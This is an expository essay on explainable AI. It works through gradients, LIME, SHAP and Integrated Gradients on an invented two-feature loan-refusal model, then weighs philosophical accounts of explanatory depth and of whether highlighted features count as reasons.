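# Superficial explanations in explainable AI: why highlighting features may not explain a prediction, and what a deeper explanation would need

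## How post-hoc explanations of AI predictions work, and the charge against them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. It became an organised field around 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme to fund it. Its best-known tools take one prediction and mark the inputs that mattered most to it, such as the words of an email, the pixels of an X-ray or the entries in a credit file.

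Critics call these explanations superficial. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a position paper by nearly fifty researchers, cites a review of 34 XAI systems that found most of the explanations shallow. It argues that the field should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and instead verify outputs or build interpretable models. But lenders still have to explain refusals. US rules entitle a refused applicant to specific reasons, and India's central bank requires lenders to give the main reasons in writing, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. A refused loan application is therefore a good example for showing what the tools compute.

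### The model as a black box

A trained model is a mathematical function. According to *What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024), engineers first choose a type of function with many adjustable numbers, and an algorithm then tunes those numbers until the outputs match past cases with little error. For a lender, the past cases are earlier customers. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a study from the bank Wells Fargo, used 50,000 simulated credit-card customers. Each record held ten features, including the age of the customer's first account and the number of recent inquiries (requests by lenders to see the credit file), and showed whether the customer defaulted within 18 months. Default is the target, the real-world outcome that the model has to predict. The model outputs a probability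 of default, and in this example the bank refuses anyone above 0.25, including one applicant at 0.294.

The function that produces that number is a neural network, made of layers of small units. Each unit adds up weighted inputs, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. This network has layers of 35, 15 and 5 units, with roughly a thousand weights in total, which is tiny by current standards. Engineers still call it a black box because, although anyone with access can print all the weights, reading them doesn't explain its predictions. No single weight represents "short credit history", and the effect of each weight depends on the others. With an additive scorecard, a clerk could fully explain a refusal by multiplying each coefficient by the difference between the refused applicant and an accepted one on that feature.

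A post-hoc explanation comes from a second calculation, run after training, that leaves the model unchanged. The result is usually a feature attribution, a score for how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. Nair and colleagues compared their refused applicant with a reference applicant whose predicted default probability was 0.016. Credit age accounted for 59.5% of the difference between the two predictions and inquiries over the past year for 31.2%, so a refusal letter would list those two features.

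### Four ways to score one application

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a cut-down model with only those two features. The formula below is an invention for illustration, with coefficients that land near the results of Nair and colleagues. Let h be the number of years by which the applicant's credit history falls short of the reference applicant's, and q the number of inquiries in the past year:

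f(h, q) = −4 + 0.4h + 0.2q + 0.075hq

Here f is the log odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), a common scale for credit models. The last term is an interaction that makes inquiries count more against someone with a short history. The refused applicant has h = 4 and q = 3. The reference applicant has zero for both and serves as the baseline, the input a method compares the case with.

| Credit history | Inquiries | Log odds f | Default probability |
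|---|---|---|---|
| baseline (h = 0) | baseline (q = 0) | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| applicant's (h = 4) | baseline (q = 0) | −2.4 | 8.3% |
| baseline (h = 0) | applicant's (q = 3) | −3.4 | 3.2% |
| applicant's (h = 4) | applicant's (q = 3) | −0.9 | 28.9% |

From baseline to applicant the log odds rise by 3.1. How much of that belongs to the history and how much to the inquiries?

The gradient, which Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed as an explanation for any classifier, does not divide the rise at all. It gives the slope of the output at the applicant's own position:

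∂f/∂h = 0.4 + 0.075q = 0.625  and  ∂f/∂q = 0.2 + 0.075h = 0.5

One more missing year would add 0.625 to the log odds, and one more inquiry would add 0.5. This comparison depends on the units. Measuring the history in months lowers its slope to about 0.05, although the model is the same. Slopes are also zero wherever the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. On the level part, the feature that caused the whole rise gets a score of zero.

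For an image classifier, the same slopes, one per pixel, form a heat map called a saliency map, as in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). The map applies only to the exact image it was computed for. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) warned that moving one pixel may produce a very different map.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the slope with a fitted line. In the version that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, the program makes variants of the case by switching some features off, runs the model on each variant, and fits a simple model g to the outputs. It looks for the g that minimises

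Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the variants, π(z) is a weight that shrinks with distance from the original case, and Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of features. With two features there are only four variants, the rows of the table. Give the applicant's own row a weight of 1 and halve the weight for each feature switched to the baseline. The best fit is then −4.4, plus 2.2 if the history is the applicant's, plus 1.2 if the inquiries are. Those scores add up to 3.4 and overshoot the true rise of 3.1, because an additive formula cannot follow the interaction. They also depend on the weights: with all four rows weighted equally, they become 2.05 and 1.05. Ribeiro and colleagues aim only at local fidelity, a good match near this one applicant.

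SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Bring in the features one at a time and note how far the output moves. If the history comes first, it adds 1.6 and the inquiries then add 1.5. If the inquiries come first, they add 0.6 and the history adds 2.5. Averaged over both orders, the history gets 2.05 and the inquiries 1.05, which sum to exactly 3.1. For n features the score of feature i is

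φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the only additive scores with all three of these properties: they add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. The proof does not settle what "absent" means. In the sum above, as in Nair and colleagues' method, an absent feature takes its baseline value. In the original SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output given the features in S, so the starting point is an average prediction rather than a particular person's. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under EU data-protection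 law, includes a SHAP plot of this kind for a refused applicant. The plot starts from an average score of 0.7 for "good credit", and the features lower it to 0.32.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, goes back to slopes but collects them along a straight path from the baseline x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the slope for the history rises from 0.4 to 0.625, with an average of 0.5125. Multiplied by four years, that average gives 2.05. The slope for inquiries averages 0.35, which gives 1.05 when multiplied by three inquiries. The total is again 3.1, as the fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees. A flat stretch at the end of the path doesn't distort the result, because the averages also include the slopes from the part where the output rises.

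Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree on this simple interaction, but they can differ on others. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and both baselines are zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that equals 1, whereas the Shapley rule splits it evenly. The researchers concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

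The choice of baseline matters more. If we compare the refused applicant with someone whose history is just as short but who has no inquiries, both methods attribute nothing to the history and the whole remaining difference of 1.5 to the inquiries. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports the same effect in simulated credit-bureau records. One applicant's main problem was a recent serious delinquency when the comparison was with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but heavy use of revolving credit when it was with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories. Each answer is correct for its own comparison, but a refusal letter that leaves out the comparison hides the choice of baseline.

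Explanation methods can disagree on ordinary data too. On the credit-risk models in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features overall, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

### What drives the output, and what drives default

"Why was I refused?" can be a question about the model (what drives its output?) or about the world (what drives default?). The formulas above address the first question, since each contains f and none includes data on who defaulted. Renftle and colleagues report a consensus that XAI algorithms primarily explain models rather than real-world phenomena. If the network has learned something false about inquiries, even a perfect attribution will reproduce it.

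Baehrens and colleagues drew this distinction in 2009, when these methods were new. They defined their gradient in two ways, one using the true probability of a class given the features and the other using the probability that the trained model computes. Only the second is available in practice, since nobody knows the true distribution.

Sudjianto and Burakov measure how much evidence a feature provides about the outcome itself. Suppose that 10% of applicants with a given record default, and that adding one applicant's revolving-credit data raises the estimate to 20%. The odds rise by a factor of 2.25, so the data provide ln(2.25) = 0.81 units of evidence about default. This amount can differ from the feature's contribution to the model's score. Once a lender knows the payment history and the inquiries, credit use may add little information about default even where it makes up a large share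 of the score. Neither quantity shows whether paying down the card would prevent a default. Finding that out would require an intervention on the balance, meaning a change to that variable alone.

SHAP can lean towards either question, depending on how it fills in the absent features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two versions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* The "interventional" version draws the absent values without regard to the known ones. The "observational" version draws them from people who resemble the case in its known features, so correlations in the data affect the scores. In a test on a model of mortality, the observational version attributed a share of the prediction to body mass index, although the model did not use it. For a refused borrower, they prefer the interventional version. On loans from the lending site LendingClub, they reset each applicant's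 features to the average in the order that the scores suggested. The interventional order cut the predicted risk of default far more, though the test does not show that anyone would have repaid. For biology, they prefer the observational version, which recovered more of the 40 genes that drove a simulated drug response.

This makes a familiar complaint ambiguous. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists the drawback of SHAP as "Correlation not cause." *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, also classes most attribution methods as associational. Yet it describes interventional Shapley scores as showing what happens to the prediction when one forces a feature to its baseline value, which is an experiment. The second and fourth rows of the table differ only in the inquiries, and the output changes by 1.5. This supports a causal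 claim about the model, that setting inquiries to zero will make it return a lower risk.

The correlation is in the records the model learned from. People who lose their jobs may apply for credit more often and also default more often. Job loss would then be a confounder, meaning that it influences both the feature (credit applications) and the target (default). An applicant who simply stopped applying for cards would improve their score without becoming more likely to repay. The complaint should therefore be that most attributions measure real effects on the model's output, but these effects aren't evidence of what causes default. However, observational SHAP does mix correlations from the data into its attributions, and some experiments give the model impossible inputs. For example, Sudjianto and Burakov point out that changing credit use without changing the balance or the limit creates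 a record that no applicant could have.

### Three claims in one charge

The word "superficial" covers at least three separate claims, and evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched.

The charge can mean that the scores misdescribe the model. The standard is then faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, rather than plausibility, how convincing it looks to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Measuring faithfulness is still an open problem, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), because researchers must rely on indirect tests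 whose results vary across tasks and models.

Afroogh and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are inevitably unfaithful, because a stand-in that matched a black box completely would itself be an interpretable model, and the black box would not need explaining. But this shows only that a short explanation leaves things out, and what it keeps can still be correct. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a short explanation that was right about something important. Their text classifier distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99% of the texts containing "Posting" belonged to the atheism class. The word was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the target in the training data but fails when conditions change.

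The charge can also mean that the scores describe the model correctly but don't support conclusions about the target. Afroogh and colleagues define an XAI explanation as concerning "how a model works, not how the world works". A model can even predict default better by using a feature unrelated to default, if that feature cancels noise in another. This isn't a problem for someone debugging the model, but it is for a scientist who reads a list of top-scoring genes as a list of causes, or an applicant who takes the refusal letter as financial advice.

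The remaining charge is that even accurate scores are not reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues promised an understanding of the "reasons behind predictions". A loan officer might explain a refusal by saying that three credit applications in a year suggest someone short of cash, who may struggle with another repayment. That connects the fact to the decision. A score of 1.05 for inquiries shows how far the output moved, but the reader has to work out why inquiries matter. Philosophers who judge an explanation by how many "what if" questions it answers would also want more than the score. Renftle and colleagues object that attribution methods ignore the model's training data and its designers' choices, which help explain why it classifies a case as it does. US law requires less. Under Regulation B, the rule on credit refusals, the reasons must relate to the factors that the lender actually considered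 or scored, so "length of credit history" and "number of recent inquiries" already count as reasons.

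## Philosophical analysis: what makes an explanation deep

The idea that an explanation can be shallow is older than XAI. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) count Newton's explanation of the tides as deep. Their "superficial and shallow" examples include the statement that a car accelerated because Mary pressed the gas pedal. They accept that this true statement explains something, but it covers very little and would not help a driver whose car didn't speed up when the pedal was pressed. In this sense, superficiality is a matter of degree, and an explanation can be superficial without being unfaithful.

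### What every explanation needs

These philosophers hold that explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out Woodward's conditions for a minimal explanation. The explanation must include a generalization, Y = g(X), that correctly links changes in X to changes in Y. It must also state the actual value of X, so that the actual value of Y follows. Finally, there must be at least one other value of X for which g predicts a different Y, and Y would have taken that predicted value if an intervention had set X to it.

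Hitchcock and Woodward illustrate this with the height of a plant:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here X₁ is the amount of water, X₂ is the amount of fertilizer, and U is unknown sources of error. The formula explains this plant's height if more water would have changed the height by roughly the amount the formula predicts. This is true even though the formula is not a law of nature and may not hold for other plants. By contrast, men who take birth-control pills never become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why, because the men wouldn't become pregnant without them either.

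Whether one thing explains another depends on the system in question. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but not the other way around. If a program calculates heights from shadows, however, the length of the shadow explains the program's output. Similarly, credit inquiries can explain a network's output whether or not they are related to default.

The two-feature credit model from the previous section meets all of Woodward's conditions. For the refused applicant, who has four missing years of credit history and three recent inquiries, it gives log odds of −0.9, or a default probability of 28.9%, above the bank's limit of 25%. With two inquiries instead of three, it gives −1.4, or 19.8%, and the bank would accept the applicant.

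### Depth as the range of changes an explanation survives

Among explanations that meet this minimum, Hitchcock and Woodward rank them by how many changes their generalizations hold under. The plant formula holds for ordinary watering but fails if a gardener pours a whole season's water on the plant on the last day, since that won't produce a giant plant. A theory of plant physiology would presumably still hold in that case, so it explains more deeply. Even a formula that used the amount of water each week instead of the total would be an improvement.

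They judge a generalization's depth by whether it covers how the same object would behave in other conditions, rather than by how many objects it applies to. They also require the generalization to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. Otherwise, a version of Galileo's law of falling bodies altered to be right at a few chosen heights and wrong everywhere between them could still qualify.

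Perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation, in their view, is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to its duration, but only near the surface of the Earth. Newton's laws include the mass and radius of the planet, so they also cover a fall on Mars. For a credit model, the training data are a background condition. A description of how the network treats inquiries may stop being true when the bank retrains the network on different customers. A generalization that included the training data as a variable would cover the new network too.

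A deeper explanation can also be less accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of old-fashioned institutional economics, which often describes particular markets well but explains little. Modern theories of industrial organization explain more but fit individual firms less closely.

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens starts from the full causal story of an event, down to the physics, and removes or weakens every statement that isn't needed for the event to follow. An explanation of why a window shattered would leave out the exact path of each shard but keep the impact of the rock. The remaining factors are the difference-makers. This procedure could produce something uselessly vague, such as "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window", so Strevens also requires cohesion, meaning that the processes an explanation covers must be similar in their fundamental physics. The best explanation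 balances generality, cohesion and accuracy. A largely admiring review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the book gives no usable measure of any of these qualities and no method for trading one against another.

The two accounts seem to disagree about how much detail an explanation of a black box should include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to Woodward that the most detailed explanation always answers the most "what if" questions. If so, no explanation could be better than a printout of all the credit network's weights, since a computer could use it to calculate the output for every possible applicant. On Strevens's account, most of that printout is irrelevant to this refusal, because small changes to most of the weights would not alter it.

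### Counterfactuals need a rule behind them

A counterfactual explanation, the main alternative to feature attribution, describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, usually the smallest one that the software can find. The best-known version comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. Their format, quoted in Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*, states the values that produced the score and then gives other values that would have produced a different one, with everything else held constant. According to Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024), proponents say that such statements cannot be false, because the software generates them by running the model itself.

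A true statement can still explain very little. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whose 2022 application of Woodward's account to AI is one of Páez's sources, illustrates this with a baseball that breaks a window. "Had the ball been slower, the window would not have broken" sounds like an explanation. "Had the Earth been much heavier, the window would not have broken" is just as true, because the ball would have dropped to the ground before reaching the window, but it baffles anyone who doesn't think of gravity. The first statement seems to explain more only because listeners fill in the missing rule themselves, that glass breaks when something hits it above a certain speed. A complete explanation states that rule, the ball's actual speed, and a lower speed at which the window would not have broken.

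Image classifiers also produce baffling counterfactuals. One model labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled the same photograph correctly when the shovel was red or blue. This counterfactual is true and the change is small, but it does not show whether the model responds to yellow objects, to yellow in that part of the image, or to mostly yellow images. Buijsman, as quoted by Páez, concludes that a counterfactual "is only helpful when it suggests a reasonable generalization". User experiments partly support this conclusion.

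Buijsman compares the depth of explanations in AI by how abstract their variables are, how broadly they generalize, and how accurately they match the model. "The image is mostly yellow" is more abstract than a list of yellow pixels, and it still works when the yellow moves to another part of the picture. But an explanation can be too abstract. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red, and also when someone tickles its chin. "It saw something red" explains a peck at a scarlet card better than "it saw something scarlet". "Something stimulated it" is even more abstract, but it is a worse explanation because it includes tickling, which played no part in that peck.

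A broad explanation can cover more than one model. One classifier recognised the tench, a fish that anglers prize, by the fingers holding it, because nearly all the training photographs showed the fish in someone's hands. More generally, models pick up irrelevant features that accompany the right label in the training data. This also explains why a hiring system rejects women for engineering jobs, and the fish classifier's developers can infer from it that they should add photographs without hands. By these criteria, the printout of weights is not a deep explanation. It matches the network perfectly, but its variables are as concrete as possible and it applies to no other model.

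### Three explanations of one refusal

We can score three explanations of the credit refusal in this way. The first, the counterpart of a saliency map, would shade each entry on the loan form according to its slope, which is 0.625 per missing year of history and 0.5 per inquiry. The second is the counterfactual that the bank would have accepted the applicant with two inquiries instead of three. The third is a rule that adds the missing years to the inquiries and refuses at seven or more. The applicant has four missing years and three inquiries, which total seven. Both the rule and the model are invented for this example.

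| | Shaded entries | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets Woodward's conditions | no | only if the reader supplies a rule | yes |
| Variables | separate entries | one entry | the total of both entries |
| Cases covered | the area right around this applicant | two | every combination of the two features |
| Accuracy | exact slopes | right in both cases | right in 45 of 49 combinations |

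The 49 combinations cover zero to six missing years and zero to six inquiries. In all four errors, the rule refuses someone the model accepts.

The shading shows which entry has the steeper slope, but the applicant can't tell whether one inquiry fewer would have been enough, because that depends on the current score and the cut-off, and the map contains neither. If the bank added them (−0.9 and about −1.1), the same slopes would give a rule for predicting the score. By that rule, one inquiry fewer brings the score to −1.4, which is low enough. The rule is exact here if only one feature changes, but with both features at the baseline it gives −4.9 instead of the correct −4.0, because it ignores the interaction. Buijsman is therefore right that a saliency map by itself does not explain the output, but a little more information can turn the same numbers into a minimal explanation. Buijsman also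 accepts that the maps are useful for spotting a model that relies on the wrong thing.

The counterfactual could lead the applicant to generalize wrongly and tell a friend that two inquiries are fine. If the friend is missing six years of credit history, the bank will refuse, because the default probability is 43%. The rule gets this case right, since six plus two is more than seven. But it would wrongly refuse someone with a full credit history and ten inquiries, whose default probability would be only 12%, and it might not hold after the model is retrained. The rule is therefore still fairly shallow, though it is the deepest of the three explanations.

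### The deep-superficial dilemma

Afroogh and colleagues argue that no explanation of a complex model can be both faithful and understandable, which they call the deep-superficial paradox. A deep explanation captures how the model works in technical detail but overwhelms its readers. A superficial one, such as a bar chart of feature importance, is easy to read but incomplete or even fabricated, and leaves people believing they understand a system when they don't.

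*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a user study of software that flags fake reviews, describes a similar conflict. Explanations that stayed close to the model risked seeming opaque or arbitrary to users. Users found other explanations helpful because they resembled the way people explain things, but such explanations can have little to do with what the model did.

Afroogh and colleagues use "deep" to mean giving faithful technical detail, while Hitchcock and Woodward use it to mean holding under many changes. The adding rule is superficial in the first sense, because the model both adds and multiplies its features. In the second sense, the rule is deeper than the slopes, even though the slopes are exact.

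The half of the dilemma that says deep explanations are hard to understand also comes partly from a definition. In a footnote, Afroogh and colleagues define deep explanations as technical ones that are "not inherently interpretable", and they exclude cases such as a well-specified linear regression because a transparent model needs no XAI. If deep explanations are hard to understand by definition, there can be no easy ones. Whether every faithful explanation of a large network is too difficult to understand is an empirical question, and the answer will vary with the reader. Afroogh and colleagues themselves say that XAI tools have mostly benefited developers, who use them for debugging.

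The other half assumes that simplifying an explanation makes it worthless as a description of the model, but physicists routinely simplify without being accused of fabrication.

### Can a false explanation be a good one?

As Sullivan reports, the philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) argues that feature-importance methods such as LIME idealize a black box in much the same way that the ideal gas law idealizes a gas. An idealization is a deliberate distortion. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they did not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related.

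Fleisher answers critics who call post-hoc explanations rationalizations. These critics note that LIME computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives different predictions, and infer that it cannot provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts both observations but rejects the inference, since the ideal gas law also misdescribes its subject and makes some wrong predictions, yet still helps us understand gases. Useful idealizations tend to make a problem simple enough to grasp, mark what makes no difference by setting it to zero, and isolate one pattern among many. LIME does all three: its formula is linear, it drops or greys out unimportant inputs, and it covers only cases similar to the one being explained. Fleisher concedes that anyone can write a simple and false model, so these features are only weak evidence of a good one. Disagreements between LIME and SHAP suggest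 that many current explanations lack proper support.

Sullivan asks how to tell a successful idealization from a deceptive one. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM used a model of nitrogen pollution that assumed, to save computing time, that nitrogen from roads travels only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later dropped. Like the gas law, the model contained a convenient falsehood, but this one changed the answer to the question people were asking.

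Sullivan's main standard, taken from Strevens, is that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference. This leads to two possible tests for XAI. One requires the explanation to give the same output as the black box for every input. In a 2019 study that Sullivan cites, the best method came close to 85% agreement, and LIME often scored lower. The other test removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied this test, but inferred that LIME and SHAP would not pass it reliably, because other researchers had built classifiers on which both methods failed to show the most important feature.

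The elimination test is easy to run on the two-feature model. Suppose the refusal letter mentions only the short credit history, which scored higher than the inquiries under every method in the previous section. Setting the inquiries to zero cuts the default probability from 28.9% to 8.3%, and the bank accepts, so the letter leaves out a feature that made a difference to the decision. In the ten-feature network of Nair and colleagues, history and inquiries together accounted for about 91% of the gap between the two predictions, but that figure alone doesn't show whether any of the other eight features affected the decision. Testing that would require resetting them and running the network again.

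This standard, which allows distortion only where it makes no difference, is stricter than Fleisher's. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food by modelling an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Sex and population size affect how bats evolve, but the model leaves them out to show how sharing can be beneficial in the long run. The explanation would fail the stricter standard, yet Fleisher counts it as a good idealization. Sullivan accepts that a method can fail by one standard of idealization and succeed by another. One suggestion is to use LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals side by side, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. But there is no rule for combining them when they conflict, and several explanations at once may confuse people outside engineering.

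Whether a distortion is acceptable also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Counterfactuals often serve as recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision next time. Such advice can include only things the applicant can change, such as paying down debt, so it leaves out the applicant's gender even if that was the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan regards this omission as legitimate if the bank presents the statement as advice, but misleading if it presents the statement as the explanation of the refusal.

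Whether an explanation misleads also depends on what the reader knows about its limits. Physicists know roughly where the gas law stops working, but a loan applicant has no idea how far LIME's formula applies, so it can mislead them even if nobody intends to deceive. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces deceptive explanations to technical limits, human biases and organisational priorities as well as to malice.

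The comparison with science therefore shows that an unfaithful explanation can have value, but someone still has to check whether a particular LIME explanation is a good idealization.

### Páez's doubts about true explanations

Páez doubts that opaque models can have true explanations at all. He argues against Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), who hold that complexity never makes anything unexplainable. In their view, one can deduce a network's output from all its weights and all the values of the input. This deduction would be an explanation of the classic form described by the philosopher Carl Hempel, in which general laws and particular facts together entail the outcome.

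Páez replies that a list of weights contains no laws. It applies only to one "custom-made predictive artifact." The many nonlinear steps also make it impossible to see how the weights relate to the original features. Páez further argues that nobody can verify which setting of the weights produced a given output, because many different settings fit the same training data about equally well.

This last argument proves less than Páez claims. Training could have produced many different networks, but the bank uses one of them and can print its weights. Only outsiders without access have to guess. The objection about laws counts against Hempel's account but not against Woodward's, which doesn't require laws, and Páez agrees that a counterfactual approach avoids this problem. The difficulty of relating the weights to the features remains. A deduction from about a thousand weights may be true, but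 no applicant could follow it, which is the problem described in the first half of the dilemma.

Páez also objects that counterfactual explanations show people how to change the output but not why it changes. Most of the tools also vary one input while holding the others fixed, as if the inputs had no causal effect on each other. In practice, paying off a loan may change several entries in a credit file at once. This is a serious problem for advice, but Sullivan points out that an explanation of the model itself need not account for how the features affect each other in the world.

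Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" and aim for understanding, which people show by what they can do with a system, such as predicting its behaviour, fixing it or using it well. For this purpose, a simplified stand-in for the model only has to be "true enough", a phrase Páez borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. An applicant who can use the adding rule to predict the friend's refusal has understood something about the bank's model, even though the rule is false. The accuracy and causal detail required depend on the user, and Páez expects far more of both in scientific work.

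Páez also believes that conceptual analysis will never produce a clear definition of explanation in AI. Analysis can still settle some narrower points. If we accept Woodward's conditions, a bare saliency map is not an explanation, however accurate its scores are. If we accept that the gas law explains anything, falsehood alone doesn't disqualify LIME. But analysis can't oblige a regulator to adopt Woodward's conditions, which require more than Regulation B does. And we would need experiments to find out whether the features that LIME drops really make no difference inside a particular network, or how many applicants would draw the right conclusion from a refusal letter.

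## Philosophical analysis: whether highlighted features are reasons

Banks call the items in a refusal letter "reasons", and makers of XAI tools often use the same word for highlighted features. Philosophers use the word for at least three different things. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the philosophy of AI, discusses which of these meanings should be the model for explanations of AI.

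### Three things called a reason

An explanatory reason is whatever brought a decision about. A motivating reason is what the decider thought counted in its favour. A normative reason is a fact that really does count in its favour, whether or not the decider noticed it. The book borrows an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez, in which John punches Peter because Peter betrayed him. John's knowledge of the betrayal explains the punch, but his motivating reason was the betrayal itself, which is a fact about Peter rather than about John's mind. The betrayal is also a normative reason only if it really counted in favour of punching Peter.

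The three can differ in a single loan refusal. Suppose a human officer handles the application with the short credit history and the three recent inquiries. The officer thinks that someone who applies for credit so often must be short of cash, and refuses. That thought is the motivating reason. But the applicant made all three inquiries while comparing offers for one car loan, so they aren't a sign of hardship and don't count in favour of refusing. The refusal is still right, because the applicant has just lost a job, which is a good reason to refuse, but the officer doesn't know about it. Another customer's default that morning was also part of the cause, since the officer might have said yes without it, but the officer would never cite it.

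If the credit network replaces the officer, the explanatory reasons remain, since the inquiries and the short history pushed the output over the bank's limit. The normative reasons also remain, because they are facts about the applicant. The dispute is about motivating reasons, and specifically whether the network in any sense took the inquiries to count against the applicant. If it did, an XAI tool could in principle give a reason explanation, which cites the considerations in light of which a decision was made.

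### The case for saying that models have reasons

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how we predict what things will do. Predicting from physics works for everything but is laborious. For a chainsaw, it is easier to use a diagram of the moving parts. For a chess computer, it is easier still to take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, rank the legal moves from wise to foolish, and expect it to play one of the best few. Zerilli claims only that something in machines can play the part that beliefs play when we predict and interpret people, not that machines literally have beliefs.

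In a network that scores prisoners for parole, the counterparts of beliefs would be the facts fed in, such as age and past offences, and the generalisations it learned in training. Suppose it gives a high score only when someone over 21 has committed an offence rated above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness. We can then predict a low score for an 18-year-old whose offence is rated 7. Zerilli reads LIME and similar tools as attempts to state such generalisations. When LIME showed that an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, it revealed a "belief" that snow indicates a wolf. Because this is a bad reason, knowing it is enough to dismiss the classification.

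Zerilli therefore argues that an explanation should be brief and should predict the system's behaviour well. When town councillors vote to ban tall buildings, we ask for the two or three considerations that influenced the majority rather than scanning the councillors' brains. On this view, a machine that does a human official's job should face the same standard, so its explanations need only predict its decisions as well as officials' stated reasons predict theirs.

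The philosopher Uwe Peters argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that human and AI decision-making are not equally opaque, because people who give a reason can afterwards act in line with it. An officer who has told one applicant that three inquiries are too many has some reason to apply the same rule to the next. The network will treat an identical applicant identically, but a LIME explanation of one refusal does not constrain how the network treats anyone else.

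In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue for explanations that give reasons because they are concerned about responsibility. In their example, a hiring manager, Herbert, puts an applicant, April, among the top three candidates, but the company's software leaves her out. Herbert can't tell whether the software is biased against Black women or has detected a useful pattern, such as that people with April's strengths soon leave for better jobs, so whichever way he decides, his choice is arbitrary. If he follows a biased recommendation and has no way of knowing it is biased, he is not morally responsible for the discrimination, and perhaps nobody is. To settle the disagreement, he needs to compare his reasons with the system's.

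Baum and colleagues think this is possible because they define motivating reasons by function. Information counts as a system's reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, even if the system isn't aware of anything. They stress that a fact can count for or against a decision, but can also strengthen, weaken or cancel another reason. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The software might treat the bribe as cancelling the credit for a Yale degree, as a mark against April's integrity, or as both. Herbert, who has low morals in the example, agrees that the degree no longer counts but regards a rich, well-connected family as an asset. He can't learn which role the bribe played from a counterfactual explanation ("without the bribe, the system would have recommended her").

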